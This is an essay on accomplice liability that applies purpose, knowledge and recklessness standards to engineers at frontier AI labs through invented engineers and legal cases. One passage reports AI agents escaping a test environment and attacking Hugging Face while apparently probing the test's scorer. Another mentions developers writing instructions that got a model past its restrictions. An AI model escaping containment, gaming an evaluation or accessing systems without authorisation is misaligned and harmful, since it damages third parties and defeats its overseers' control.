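# When AI Lab Engineers Are Accomplices: Purpose, Knowledge, Substantial Effect and Specific Direction

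## Principals, accomplices and the four mental states

Complicity, which lawyers also call accomplice liability or aiding and abetting, is responsibility for helping someone else do wrong. The principal is the person who commits the wrong, and an accomplice is responsible for that wrong because she helped or encouraged the principal. Few people doubt that helpers can deserve blame, but judges and philosophers disagree about what a helper must want or know and how much her help must matter.

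That disagreement matters for people who work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of them think the technology they are advancing could do enormous harm. A rank-and-file engineer, meaning a technical employee who does not decide what the lab builds or releases, is not an obvious principal in any wrong the lab might commit, so the natural charge against her is that she helped the lab commit it.

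### A burglary and a getaway driver

A man breaks into a jeweller's shop at night and empties the safe. A woman waits in a car round the corner and drives him home. Only he entered the shop and took anything, so only he meets the definition of burglary, but in England she is guilty of it too. Dyson's *Principals without Distinction* traces this rule to an Act of 1861, which allows a court to try and punish anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an offence as if they were the principal. American lawyers generally hold the same view. Capps's *Accomplice Liability* (2020) sets out, and then attacks, the conventional understanding that a person can be guilty of a crime either by committing it or by aiding or abetting it.

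Lawyers call the driver's liability derivative because it depends on the burglar's crime. If he gives up on the doorstep, she is not an accomplice to burglary, whatever she had hoped for, though a prosecutor might still charge her with conspiracy. Stewart (2014), in *Complicity*, gives the example of someone who posts a crowbar to a friend in prison so that he can break out. The friend dies before the parcel arrives, so the sender is not complicit in anything. This dependence used to be stricter. Before 1848 an English court could not convict someone who had helped with a felony beforehand until it had convicted the principal. The principal must still have done wrong, but a modern court can convict the driver even if the police never catch the burglar or he turns out to be insane.

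Prosecutors must prove two things about the driver. The UK Supreme Court restated them in R v Jogee, a 2016 murder appeal, and warned that they sound "beguilingly simple". The conduct element (*actus reus*) is that she assisted or encouraged the crime. The mental element (*mens rea*) is that she intended to assist or encourage it, knowing any existing facts that made it criminal.

English courts set a low bar for the conduct element. The help can take any form, and prosecutors need not show that it had any positive effect on the principal or the outcome, according to *R v Jogee (Appellant)*, a summary of the ruling by the British law-reform charity JUSTICE. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) collects English and American cases in which very little was enough, such as holding a thief's baby while he took cash from a register, or bringing a bootlegger his lunch so that he could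 keep working. International criminal courts have also required that the help have a substantial effect on the crime. A getaway driver easily meets either standard, so her liability will usually depend on her mental state.

### Four states of mind

The usual terms for guilty states of mind come from the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, many of which copied it. It lists four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The driver in the burglary could act with any of the four while doing exactly the same thing.

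A person acts with purpose towards a result when bringing it about is her "conscious object". Stewart, borrowing from the legal scholar Jeroen Blomsma, suggests testing for purpose by asking whether she would feel that she had failed if the crime did not succeed. Suppose the driver has planned the burglary with the burglar and expects a third of the jewels. She wants the burglary to succeed and would feel that she had failed if it did not.

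Knowledge does not require such a wish. A person knows a fact when she is aware of it, and acts knowingly towards a result when she is aware that it is "practically certain" to follow. Suppose the driver is instead a taxi driver whose passenger tells her on the way that he is about to rob the shop and would like her to wait. She waits and charges her usual fare. She would be content if he changed his mind and still paid. Her service is ordinary-course help, meaning help supplied to a wrongdoer on the same terms as to everybody else.

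Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". This time the passenger says nothing, but the driver notices the gloves, the torch and the empty holdall. She realises that he may well be a burglar, though he may also be an electrician on a night call, and she drives him anyway. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) describes a similar case in which a bedridden employee wants some papers from his employer's safe, so he gives the combination to a man he knows to be a career burglar. He sees the danger of a later theft and decides that the papers are worth it. Two features of the definition will matter for engineers. It sets no fixed percentage, and it includes a moral judgement, since the risk must be unjustifiable and running it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient may therefore run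 a very large risk of killing him without being reckless.

Negligence is the failure to notice such a risk when one should have. The driver is on the phone throughout and never wonders why her passenger is climbing out of a window with a clinking bag, though a reasonable driver would have wondered. Unlike the reckless driver, she is unaware of the risk.

Another driver falls between knowledge and recklessness. She is nearly sure what the passenger is up to, and when he starts to explain, she tells him she would rather not hear it. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, which is strong suspicion combined with a deliberate refusal to confirm it. The *Model Penal Code* deals with it by widening the definition of knowledge, so that a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it does not exist. Because the rule depends on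 how probable she thinks the fact is, it does not cover a driver who feels only vague unease and avoids asking.

Whether each driver is guilty of burglary depends on the state of mind the local law requires of an accomplice, and legislatures have chosen different standards. According to Capps, a helper in Missouri must act with the purpose of promoting the crime, while in Washington she need only know that her help will promote or facilitate it. Stewart writes that most civil-law systems in continental Europe require only *dolus eventualis*, a lower standard that he treats as loosely equivalent to recklessness.

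| The driver | Purpose required | Knowledge enough | Recklessness (roughly) enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the burglary to succeed | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knows of it and does not care | Not guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Suspects it and drives anyway | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Should have suspected it | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Courts don't always apply the mental states as the table lists them. Stewart argues that judges who formally require knowledge often accept something closer to recklessness, partly because nobody can strictly know what another person will do. In some American states, negligence can in effect be enough, because a person who is already an accomplice to one crime is also liable for further crimes that were its natural and probable consequence. If the driver wants the burglary, and the burglar beats a night watchman she never thought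 about, she may be guilty of the assault too. Kadish objects that this convicts people of crimes for which they lack the required culpability. The objection seems fair, since wanting a burglary doesn't mean wanting someone hurt.

### Helping a wrong and causing a harm

The third row of the table raises the question Kadish set out to answer, which is why recklessness can be enough to convict someone of causing a harm but not of helping with a crime. A driver who recklessly speeds through town and kills a pedestrian can be convicted of manslaughter, but if she recklessly drives a burglar to his burglary, an English or American court will ordinarily acquit her of the burglary.

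Kadish finds three considerations behind the difference. The first is fairness in matching guilt to crime. Burglary, for example, requires an intention to steal, which a reckless helper lacks. The second is that people would have to keep wondering what customers and neighbours might do with lawful goods and favours. The third is individualism, the view that each person answers for her own choices and not for what others choose to do. He thinks legislators could meet the fairness concern by allowing reckless complicity only in crimes that a principal can commit recklessly. The second concern does not persuade him, since courts already punish people who recklessly cause harm and commerce continues. He regards individualism as the real basis for the rule, but finds it questionable. He did not recommend changing the rule, however, because he distrusted any large extension of criminal liability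 given how American criminal justice works in practice.

Individualism also shapes what lawyers mean by "causing". On the traditional view, someone else's free and informed choice breaks the causal chain between a person's act and a harm. In Capps's example, a man who programs a drone to steal a wallet commits theft, because the drone makes no choice, but a woman who pays a man to steal it is guilty only as his accomplice. Capps finds this distinction hard to believe. When the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe accused President Truman of committing massacres at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, her critics disputed the word "massacres", but Capps knows of none who replied that the pilots had committed them instead. The legal theorist Michael Moore goes further and holds that helpers cause the harms they help with, so that the separate category of accomplice is superfluous.

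The category survives partly because some helpers seem to make no difference to the outcome. Kaiserman describes State v Tally, an 1894 Alabama case in which four brothers rode to the next town to kill a man, and the defendant ordered a telegraph operator not to deliver a message warning the victim. The state could not prove that the warning would have saved him. The court still held the defendant responsible as an accomplice to murder because he had made the killing easier. The legal philosopher John Gardner asks the general moral question of what a person should make of her own part in wrongs that others will commit whatever she does. Anyone who believes that a colleague or competitor would otherwise do the same work faces this question.

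Whether an engineer is a principal or an accomplice matters in practice. Recklessness may be enough for guilt if she causes a harm herself, but if she helps another person commit a crime, the prosecutor will usually have to prove more than recklessness, at least in English-speaking countries.

### Legal guilt and moral blame

A criminal court decides only whether the prosecution has proved, beyond reasonable doubt, every element of an offence that the law defined beforehand. The answer is yes or no. Moral blame comes in degrees and can attach to conduct that no statute forbids, and a person can deserve it for being callous as well as for doing damage. Courts take some account of degrees of blame in sentencing, and Capps thinks that is the right place to do so. Kaiserman replies that this is sometimes impossible, because in England a murder conviction carries a mandatory life sentence, even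 for a helper whose assistance was trivial. He also thinks the label "murderer" is an injustice to such a person whatever the sentence.

Public opinion gives some support to both sides of that exchange. Kaiserman cites a study of attitudes in England and Wales in which nearly 80% of people thought murder charges inappropriate for those who help or encourage others to kill. Stewart cites research in which people wanted to punish accomplices who were merely knowing, or even reckless. The two findings are compatible, because people can think that a helper deserves some punishment but should not be convicted of the principal's crime. If this view is common, ordinary moral judgement condemns more helpers than a purpose rule does and distinguishes more finely among them. But two surveys on different questions are weak evidence that it is common, and Stewart warns against assuming that such attitudes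 hold everywhere.

A person's moral blame can be greater or less than their legal guilt. The taxi driver who knowingly waits for a burglar goes free in Missouri, but her friends may reasonably think worse of her. An accomplice can also be worse than the principal, as in Dyson's example of Professor Moriarty, who leaves the crimes to his subordinates. Legislators have reasons to keep the threshold for accomplices high, such as the severity of prison and the danger of frightening people out of lawful trade, but these are much weaker reasons for a private person to withhold moral judgement.

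### Four engineers at a frontier lab

Four invented engineers make these distinctions concrete. All are rank-and-file employees of the same frontier lab.

Asha builds training infrastructure, the hardware and software the lab uses to train its models. She thinks there is a 10% chance that such systems will cause a catastrophe, and she hopes it never happens. Catastrophe is not her purpose, and a 10% chance is far from practical certainty. The question in her case is whether taking that risk is justified.

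Ben adapts a model for a customer he knows will use it to find and unlawfully detain members of a minority. The customer is an identifiable principal who intends a specific crime. The example leaves open whether Ben cares about the detentions.

Chen does safety research, which most people would praise. His work may well make the lab's models less dangerous, but it also makes their release easier to approve. If those releases turn out to be wrongful, he has helped bring them about.

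Dana suspects serious danger and avoids reading the company's risk reports, like the taxi driver who stops her passenger from explaining. But the taxi driver suspects a particular man of a particular burglary, whereas it is not yet clear whether the danger Dana suspects would involve a crime, or whose.

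## Whose wrong could an AI engineer be helping?

Anyone who accuses an engineer of complicity has to say what wrong she helped with and who committed it. At a frontier lab there are four plausible answers. A user may commit a crime with the model's help, or a government may use an ordinary product against its own people. An AI system may do harm that no human intended. The company may also wrong people by exposing them to a grave risk, even if the harm never occurs.

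### A user commits a crime with the model

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, a student. Prosecutors later examined conversations in which Ikner had asked OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, about a gun and about when the student union would be busiest. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Florida Opens ChatGPT Criminal Inquiry* (2026). Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing murder charges. In Florida, as in England, a court can treat a person who aids or counsels a crime as a principal in it if someone commits or attempts the crime.

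The main difficulty with the case is that ChatGPT is not a person. If a jury convicts Ikner, that will establish the principal wrong, but prosecutors would still need a helper they can convict, either an employee or the company itself. Uthmeier's subpoena asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats of harm, and for records of how it co-operates with the police, so he seems to be looking for what people at the company knew and decided. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a civil suit brought by a woman who blames ChatGPT for encouraging the shooting, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

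Florida's civil case has moved faster than the criminal one. Uthmeier sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, and in September he asked the court to stop the company from developing new models without outside supervision, according to La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*. That month he also said he would push for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may doubt that existing law reaches OpenAI, or he may only want heavier punishments. No court has yet tested whether a chatbot's makers can be accomplices to a shooting, and by early December Uthmeier had apparently charged neither OpenAI nor anyone who works there. Ikner's lawyers were asking for the files of the criminal investigation,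 and WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* gives 8 June 2027 as the start of his trial.

Even if a court accepted that argument, most engineers would have only a remote connection to the crime, since those who trained the model had never heard of Ikner. The employees who handle reports of dangerous users are closer. In June 2025 OpenAI closed an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar for breaking its rules on violent content. It did not alert the police because it judged that the conversations did not show an imminent and credible danger. The following February, Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs have sued, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). Their central complaint is that the company failed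 to warn anyone, which is a different accusation from helping the killer.

Prosecutors in Shanghai did not have to show that AI developers had helped someone else commit a crime, because they accused the developers of committing it themselves. According to the Chinese press, in September 2025 a district court convicted two people behind Alien Chat, an app for conversing with invented companions, of producing obscene material for profit. It sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. Users had prompted the sexual replies, but the court treated the developers as the producers, partly because they had written instructions that got the underlying model past its restrictions. A higher Shanghai court heard their appeal in January 2026 and adjourned without a decision. This approach does not work for every offence. It makes some sense to say that a program's owners produced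 what it wrote, but not that OpenAI's engineers fired the gun in Florida.

### A government misuses the product

Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, gives a hypothetical case with a much clearer principal. An intelligence officer oversees the development of a system that flags people by ethnic and religious profile. The officer sees that the system is biased and open to misuse, but thinks national security justifies it. The government then uses the flagged data to round up and detain members of the targeted group. Human officials have committed the wrong, possibly the crime against humanity of persecution, and the officer helped them. It matters little that the help came early or from far away, because international tribunals have accepted assistance that was remote in time and place.

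Coco thinks the officer could be guilty of aiding and abetting wherever knowledge is enough. This seems slightly too quick, because knowing that the government could misuse the system, rather than that it will, looks closer to recklessness.

The gap is wider for someone who builds a harmless product. Suppose an engineer improves a general translation tool, and three years later a new government uses it to read a minority's private messages and arrest them. The arrests are wrong and her work helped, but when she did the work there was no plan for her to know about. Learning of it afterwards doesn't make her an accomplice through work she has already done, but it does change her legal position for any work she does from then on. Coco gives the example of a supplier that provides or maintains an AI system for a client, knowing that the client intends to use it for crime. The supplier may be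 liable under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, which has a separate rule for people who contribute to a group's crimes.

Ben, whose customer plans unlawful detentions, is in the supplier's position. His product may be harmless when others use it, but he knows who this customer is.

### An AI system does harm that nobody intended

In both of those cases, the wrongdoer is a human. Many people who worry about advanced AI worry instead that a system will do terrible harm of its own accord. Coco argues that nobody could be an accomplice to that, because an accomplice must assist a crime, and a crime requires someone with the necessary mental element. AI systems, as lawyers usually conceive of them, have neither legal personality nor the capacity for a guilty mind. So if a fully autonomous system carried out all of the harmful conduct, there would be no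 crime to aid. Coco allows that the answer would change if the law one day attributed personality and a guilty mind to machines.

Coco is writing about international criminal law, but his argument rests on the derivative nature of accomplice liability, which domestic lawyers accept too. It creates a difficulty only when no human had a guilty state of mind that the law recognises for the crime. A person who deliberately uses an autonomous system to commit a crime is a principal, and the system is his tool. One of Coco's examples is an official who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it will strike hospitals and refugee shelters. Another is a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city although he knows that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before. The general could also be a principal, because the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted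 recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians.

Something close to this happened in July 2026. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps without supervision) running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted this. American federal law makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorisation. On Coco's reasoning, nobody did so, so the engineers who built the agents did not aid a hacking offence.

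This is an uncomfortable result, because if 700 people had co-operated for two days to break into a company's systems, no one would hesitate to call it a crime. Courts already convict accomplices whose principals turn out to be insane, but those cases differ because an insane burglar is still a person who meant to take the jewels, and the court excuses him for what he did. On the dominant view, software has done nothing that needs excusing. Some scholars would close the gap by holding AI systems criminally responsible. Coco rejects this, partly because punishment cannot work on a system that cannot suffer or feel guilt. I think he is right about that, but even if there was no hacking crime, someone may still have done wrong.

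California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI over the attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. Ignoring such signs would be reckless, while missing them would be at most negligent. These are allegations in a civil suit, which OpenAI can contest, and they concern the company rather than any particular employee. But if they are true, the principal was OpenAI rather than an AI agent, and its wrong began before any agent reached Hugging Face.

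### The company imposes a grave risk

On a common view, a drunk driver who gets home safely has still wronged the people he passed on the way. The company might likewise wrong people by exposing them to serious and unjustified danger, whatever happens afterwards. The *Model Penal Code* also includes a minor offence of recklessly endangering another person, which requires no injury, and the same behaviour can be manslaughter if someone dies.

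Many places require an accomplice to intend the crime, which is hard to apply to a reckless killing because nobody intends one. Section 2.06(4) of the Code deals with this by separating the principal's conduct from its result. When a crime is defined by its result, as manslaughter is, an accomplice in the conduct is also an accomplice in the crime if she has the state of mind towards the result that the crime requires. Suppose a passenger urges a friend to race through town, and the car kills a pedestrian. If the passenger wanted the speeding and was aware that someone could die, she can be an accomplice to manslaughter without having wanted the death, because the crime doesn't require the driver to have wanted it either.

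Lawyers call this complicity in recklessness, which is easily confused with the reckless complicity that Kadish wrote about. His bedridden employee did not mean to help with any theft, whereas the passenger means to help with the speeding and is reckless only about its result. Kadish's suggested rule for crimes of recklessness would go further than the Code, since it could also cover someone who lends a friend his car, suspecting that the friend will race it.

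State v McVay (Rhode Island, 1926) shows how complicity in an unintended killing works among people who work together. A steamer's boiler exploded and killed passengers. Prosecutors charged the captain and the ship's engineer with manslaughter for using a boiler they knew to be unsafe, and a third man with telling them to use it. He argued that nobody can be an accessory before the fact to an unintended killing. The court rejected this, since a person can intend the use of the boiler and know of the danger without intending the explosion. At a frontier lab, the engineer would usually be helping the executives who decide, rather than the other way round, but the same reasoning applies. An engineer's job is to make the training run succeed, so she has the purpose of promoting the conduct and could not use lack of purpose as a defence. Under the Code, the remaining argument would be about whether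 she was reckless towards the deaths.

Prosecutors can also charge people directly for creating a danger, rather than as accomplices, though they have had mixed results when the danger came from a product. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers on criminal liability and AI, describes how Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto caught fire and three people died. They argued that executives had known of the design flaw and disregarded it to save money. The jury acquitted the company. In 2018, a self-driving car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and declined to charge its engineers. They did charge the backup driver, who had been streaming a programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

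Rank-and-file staff are not necessarily safe, since the only person convicted in the Tempe case was a low-ranking employee, and her offence was one of imposing a risk. But she was in the car and could have braked, whereas the engineers had worked on the system long before the crash. Prosecutors have done better against individuals who had specific warnings. James and Jennifer Crumbley bought a gun for their troubled son days before he killed four students at his school in Michigan. *‘It’s all about what was known and when’* (Sanchez, 2025) reports that prosecutors accused them of manslaughter for disregarding the risk, and that each received a sentence of 10 to 15 years. The prosecutors did not have to show that the parents had helped him commit murder. Four cases are too few to support a rule, but they suggest that juries find it easier to blame people for ignoring a danger from a particular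 son or dog than for ignoring a danger in a product that thousands of people helped to make.

I mention a dog because of People v Knoller, a Californian case that the same guide discusses. People had repeatedly warned the defendant about her two huge dogs, which had been involved in about thirty incidents before they killed a neighbour. The jury convicted her of murder.

### What Asha knows

The choice between these wrongs matters most for Asha, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. If the wrong is the catastrophe, she is at most reckless, because she thinks it probably won't happen. She is therefore not an accomplice wherever the law requires an accomplice to act with purpose or knowledge towards that harm.

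If the wrong is exposing the public to that chance, it is already happening, and Asha helps with it every working day. She knows that her infrastructure makes it possible for the company to train the system, and she believes that the danger is real. The knowledge requirement, which seemed to protect her, may therefore be fully met. So two people can agree on every fact about Asha, including her state of mind, and still disagree about whether she knowingly helps with a wrong, because they have different wrongs in mind.

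Redescribing a chance of harm as a wrong that is certain works only where the principal has created the danger, as Asha believes her employer has. If it worked everywhere, everyone who is reckless about helping would count as a knowing helper, and the difference between the two mental states would disappear. A taxi driver who merely suspects that her passenger is a burglar doesn't know that she is helping to impose a risk of burglary. He may be an electrician, in which case he has imposed no risk on anyone and the uncertainty is only in her mind. A lab that trains a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe has put people in danger even if no catastrophe follows.

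The case against Asha still has two weak points. One is that 10% is her own estimate. A colleague with the same evidence might say one in a thousand, and it is odd to say that she knows a probability on which informed people differ so much. She can know that the company is taking some risk, but whether she knows that the risk is grave depends on how good her reasons are. The beliefs of people inside the labs therefore matter, and a later section covers them.

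The other weak point is the state of mind of the company's leaders. Executives who sincerely think the danger is negligible are not reckless, however worried their engineers may be. This defence is harder for leaders who have warned in public about extinction. Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026), a hostile comment piece, reports that Florida's motion against OpenAI uses the company's own statements about existential risk. Such statements are some evidence that leaders were aware of the risk, but they don't show that the leaders thought it unjustified, since a leader may believe that the risk is real and worth running.

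### The objection that there is no wrong

Many people who work at frontier labs would say that this leader is right. Developing AI is lawful, and governments and millions of customers want the results. The risk may also be justified. AI could save many lives by improving medicine, and if dangerous systems are coming anyway, it may be safer for careful people to build them first. If the company is doing nothing wrong, Asha isn't an accomplice, however much she knows. Similarly, a nurse who hands a scalpel to a surgeon knows that the patient may die, but she isn't an accomplice because the surgeon is doing nothing wrong.

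I think this is the best objection to calling these engineers accomplices, because it would defeat the charge whatever threshold one chose for the mental element or the conduct element. But the objection shouldn't rest too heavily on the work being lawful. Making cars is lawful, and prosecutors still charged Ford over the way it made one. Criminal courts can punish people for doing a lawful thing recklessly, such as driving, and moral blame depends even less on whether a statute forbids the activity.

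The claim of justification is stronger, but the comparison with surgery is a poor one. A patient usually agrees to the operation and stands to benefit from it, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have not agreed to the risk. Consent can't be necessary for every risk, or nobody could fly an aeroplane over a town. But regulators accept the risks from aeroplanes and power stations only when they are very small. If Asha's 10% is anywhere near correct, the benefits would have to be extraordinary to justify the risk, though if the true figure is tiny, the ordinary benefits of the technology might be enough. People who disagree about whether there is a principal wrong here often disagree about that number, which we can't get from complicity law or moral philosophy.

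"Building AI" is also too broad to justify or condemn as a whole. Someone can think the enterprise is worthwhile and still think that a particular release was reckless, or that a company should not have tested dangerous models in an environment they could escape from. Bonta's complaint is mostly about particular decisions like these. On that view, the question for Asha is which of the company's decisions her infrastructure serves. If it served all of them equally, she helped with the bad ones as well as the good ones. The same is true of Chen, whose safety work makes releases easier to approve. If a release is reckless, he has still helped with it, even though his motives are good.

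None of this helps Ben. Unlawful detention is a wrong whether or not the model he adapted was worth building.

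## Purpose: helping because one wants the wrong to succeed

Ben knows that his customer will detain people unlawfully, and he adapts the model anyway. That is not enough to convict him in Missouri, or in other places where an accomplice must act with purpose. A prosecutor would also have to prove that he helped in order to bring about the detentions or make them easier.

Lawyers read the purpose requirement in two ways. On the desire reading, the helper must want the crime to succeed, so that its failure would disappoint her. On the choice reading, she must choose to take part in the crime knowing what it is, whatever her feelings about it. Suppose a getaway driver would be relieved if the burglary fell through, and drives only because she promised her brother. She meets the requirement on the choice reading, but probably not on the desire reading. An engineer with doubts about her employer's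 plans is in a similar position. American judges have used language that supports both readings.

### Banknotes and sugar

In the 1930s a man named Peoni sold counterfeit banknotes in the Bronx to Regno, who resold them to Dorsey. Police arrested Dorsey while he was trying to spend them in Brooklyn. All three knew that the notes were fake. Peoni had possessed them only in the Bronx, outside the Brooklyn prosecutors' district, so the prosecutors had to show that he was responsible for Dorsey's possession. They argued that Dorsey's possession was the natural consequence of the first sale, since Peoni knew that Regno would probably resell the notes.

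In *United States v. Peoni*, Judge Learned Hand (1938) thought this would be a good argument in a civil case, where an innocent person who took the notes from Dorsey could sue Peoni for the loss, but not in a criminal one. Hand traced the federal accessory statute's wording back through English law to the Middle Ages and concluded that the old definitions had nothing to do with how probable the crime was. Writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, he held that a helper must join in the venture, treat it as something he "wishes to bring about", and act to make it succeed. Peoni's involvement ended when Regno paid him. It made no difference to him whether Regno spent the notes or found another buyer, so the court overturned his conviction.

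Stewart's test for purpose gives the same answer, because Peoni would still have had his money if Regno had lost the notes on the way home. The case also shows that a purpose rule, usually defended as a protection for honest shopkeepers, can protect a criminal selling goods that have no lawful use.

Two years later Hand applied the rule to people who sold lawful goods. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Falcone* (1940), some of the defendants charged with conspiring to run illegal stills had supplied sugar or yeast that ended up with the distillers. Hand held that a seller's knowledge was not enough and that he must make the venture his own and "have a stake in its outcome". According to LexPlug's study guide *United States v. Falcone*, Hand accepted that the sellers might have had a moral duty to refuse the business, but thought selling was entirely different from joining in running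 the stills. One seller, Nicholas Nole, had hidden behind a cousin's name. Hand thought Nole probably just wanted to avoid detection, so the secrecy didn't prove he had a stake in the stills.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed later that year that merely supplying an illicit distiller is not conspiracy, which requires an agreement. It did not decide whether the sellers were accomplices, because prosecutors had not charged them with aiding and abetting.

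Hand's phrase is unclear. A regular supplier has some stake in his customers' survival, because he loses sales if the police close the stills. Presumably Hand meant a more direct interest, such as a share of the profits. Many engineers at frontier labs own shares in their employer, which gives them a stake in the company's success, though not in a crime that a user commits with its product. But if the alleged wrong is the company's own reckless training of a dangerous system, an engineer with shares has a stake in the venture that prosecutors would complain about.

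### The Model Penal Code

The drafters of the *Model Penal Code* discussed Peoni at length and nearly rejected its purpose requirement. *Untying the Gordian Knot of Mens Rea Requirements for Accomplices* (Hurd and Moore, 2016) reports that Herbert Wechsler, who was responsible for that part of the Code, proposed that knowledge should be enough when the help was substantial. The American Law Institute voted his proposal down. New York later adopted part of it through a separate offence called criminal facilitation.

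Under section 2.06(3)(a) of the final text, a person is an accomplice if, "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the commission of the offense," she solicits the principal to commit it, aids or agrees or tries to aid him in planning or committing it, or fails to make a proper effort to prevent it when she has a legal duty to do so. Since the Code defines purpose as a conscious object, this looks like the desire reading. But "facilitating" leaves some room for argument. A locksmith who teaches a burglar to open safes may aim to make the burglary easier, because that is what the burglar is paying for, without caring whether he goes through with it.

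### Rosemond and the reluctant accomplice

The US Supreme Court came closest to choosing between the two readings in a case about a failed drug deal. Three people drove to a park to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer punched one of them and took the drugs, and one of the sellers fired several shots as the buyers fled. Witnesses disagreed about which seller had the gun. Prosecutors charged one seller, Justus Rosemond, under a statute that adds years to the sentence of anyone who uses or carries a gun during a drug crime. They argued that even if he had not fired, he had aided the person who did. He received an extra ten years.

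In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), Justice Elena Kagan held that helping with the drug deal satisfied the conduct element, since the deal was half of the crime, but that the mental element had to cover the whole crime, including the gun. She quoted Hand's test with approval, but her explanation of it suits the choice reading, because it treats anyone who takes an active part in a criminal scheme "knowing its extent and character" as intending the crime.

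Rosemond's lawyers had asked the court to read purpose as desire. They described a driver who spends the journey trying to persuade a robber to leave his gun behind, and said he should not be guilty of armed robbery. Kagan replied with the example of a driver who argues for robbing a convenience store, loses the argument, and drives his friends to a bank instead. He is guilty of bank robbery despite his misgivings. She wrote that it makes no legal difference whether an accomplice takes part "with a happy heart or a sense of foreboding".

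Her rule applies only if the helper learns of the gun early enough to do something about it, most obviously to leave. A dealer who first sees a gun when the sale is under way may have no safe way out, and finishing the sale quietly may be the best way to prevent a shooting. The trial judge had not explained this requirement to the jury, so the Court set aside the judgment and sent the case back. Unlike this dealer, an engineer who discovers halfway through a project that it serves a crime can usually resign.

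Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected to this limit in a partial dissent (reproduced on FindLaw). He thought that Kagan had confused intent with motive, which she denied. Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* stole a loaf to feed his family, but he still intended to steal it. Alito is surely right that motive and intent are different. An engineer who intends to help with something wrongful can't defend herself by saying that she did it for the salary or because she hoped to make the technology safer, although her reasons may affect how much we blame her.

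Alito also noted that some of the Court's earlier cases require purpose while others seem to accept knowledge, and that the majority had not said which was right. Kagan's opinion leaves a large gap, because a footnote says that the Court was not considering people who "incidentally facilitate" a crime rather than actively taking part, such as the owner of a gun store who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used". The Court expressed no view about what would show that he had the necessary intent. In *Opinion analysis*, the law professor Rory Little wrote that the decision comes close to settling whether accomplices need purpose or only knowledge, but that this footnote leaves the matter unclear. Kinports (2015), in *Rosemond, Mens Rea, and the Elements of Complicity*, thinks the ruling shows how confused this area of law is, and argues that prosecutors should have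 to prove purpose at least for every part of the principal's conduct.

Whether an engineer counts as intending a wrong could depend on the wrong. If a stranger uses her lab's chatbot to plan a shooting, she is much further from the crime than the gun seller, who met his customer. But she works on the lab's own projects every day, so she isn't an incidental supplier to them. If one of those projects were criminal and she knew what made it so, Kagan's reasoning would count her as intending the crime, however much foreboding she felt.

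### Gun makers and an internet provider

The Court has since applied Hand's test to companies that knew some of their customers were breaking the law. In Smith & Wesson v. Mexico (2025), the Mexican government accused American gun makers of aiding dealers who sold illegally to traffickers supplying the drug cartels. A federal statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse of their products, but not if they knowingly break the laws on gun sales, which includes aiding someone else's illegal sale. The Court therefore had to apply the criminal law of complicity in a civil case.

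Writing for a unanimous Court, Kagan held that Mexico's complaint did not plausibly show that the companies had aided the dealers. The companies may well have known that some dealers were breaking the law, but they supplied all dealers on the same terms, and Mexico had not identified any criminal dealers they had singled out for help. Their failure to police the dealers more strictly was an omission. Mexico also pointed to guns with Spanish-language names, which many law-abiding people also like. The ruling built on Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), in which the Court refused to hold social media companies responsible for a terrorist attack.

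Cox v. Sony (2026) reached a similar result in copyright law. Record companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music, and a jury awarded the companies a billion dollars. The Supreme Court held that a provider isn't liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing. It must intend its service to be used for infringement. A plaintiff can show this intent by proving, for example, that the provider encouraged infringement or designed the service for it. This was a civil case, but a general supplier will rarely know more about its customers' wrongdoing than Cox learned from the notices, and that knowledge didn't make Cox liable.

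These decisions help an engineer who works on a general product. They help Ben much less, because he isn't supplying everyone on the same terms.

### England and the International Criminal Court

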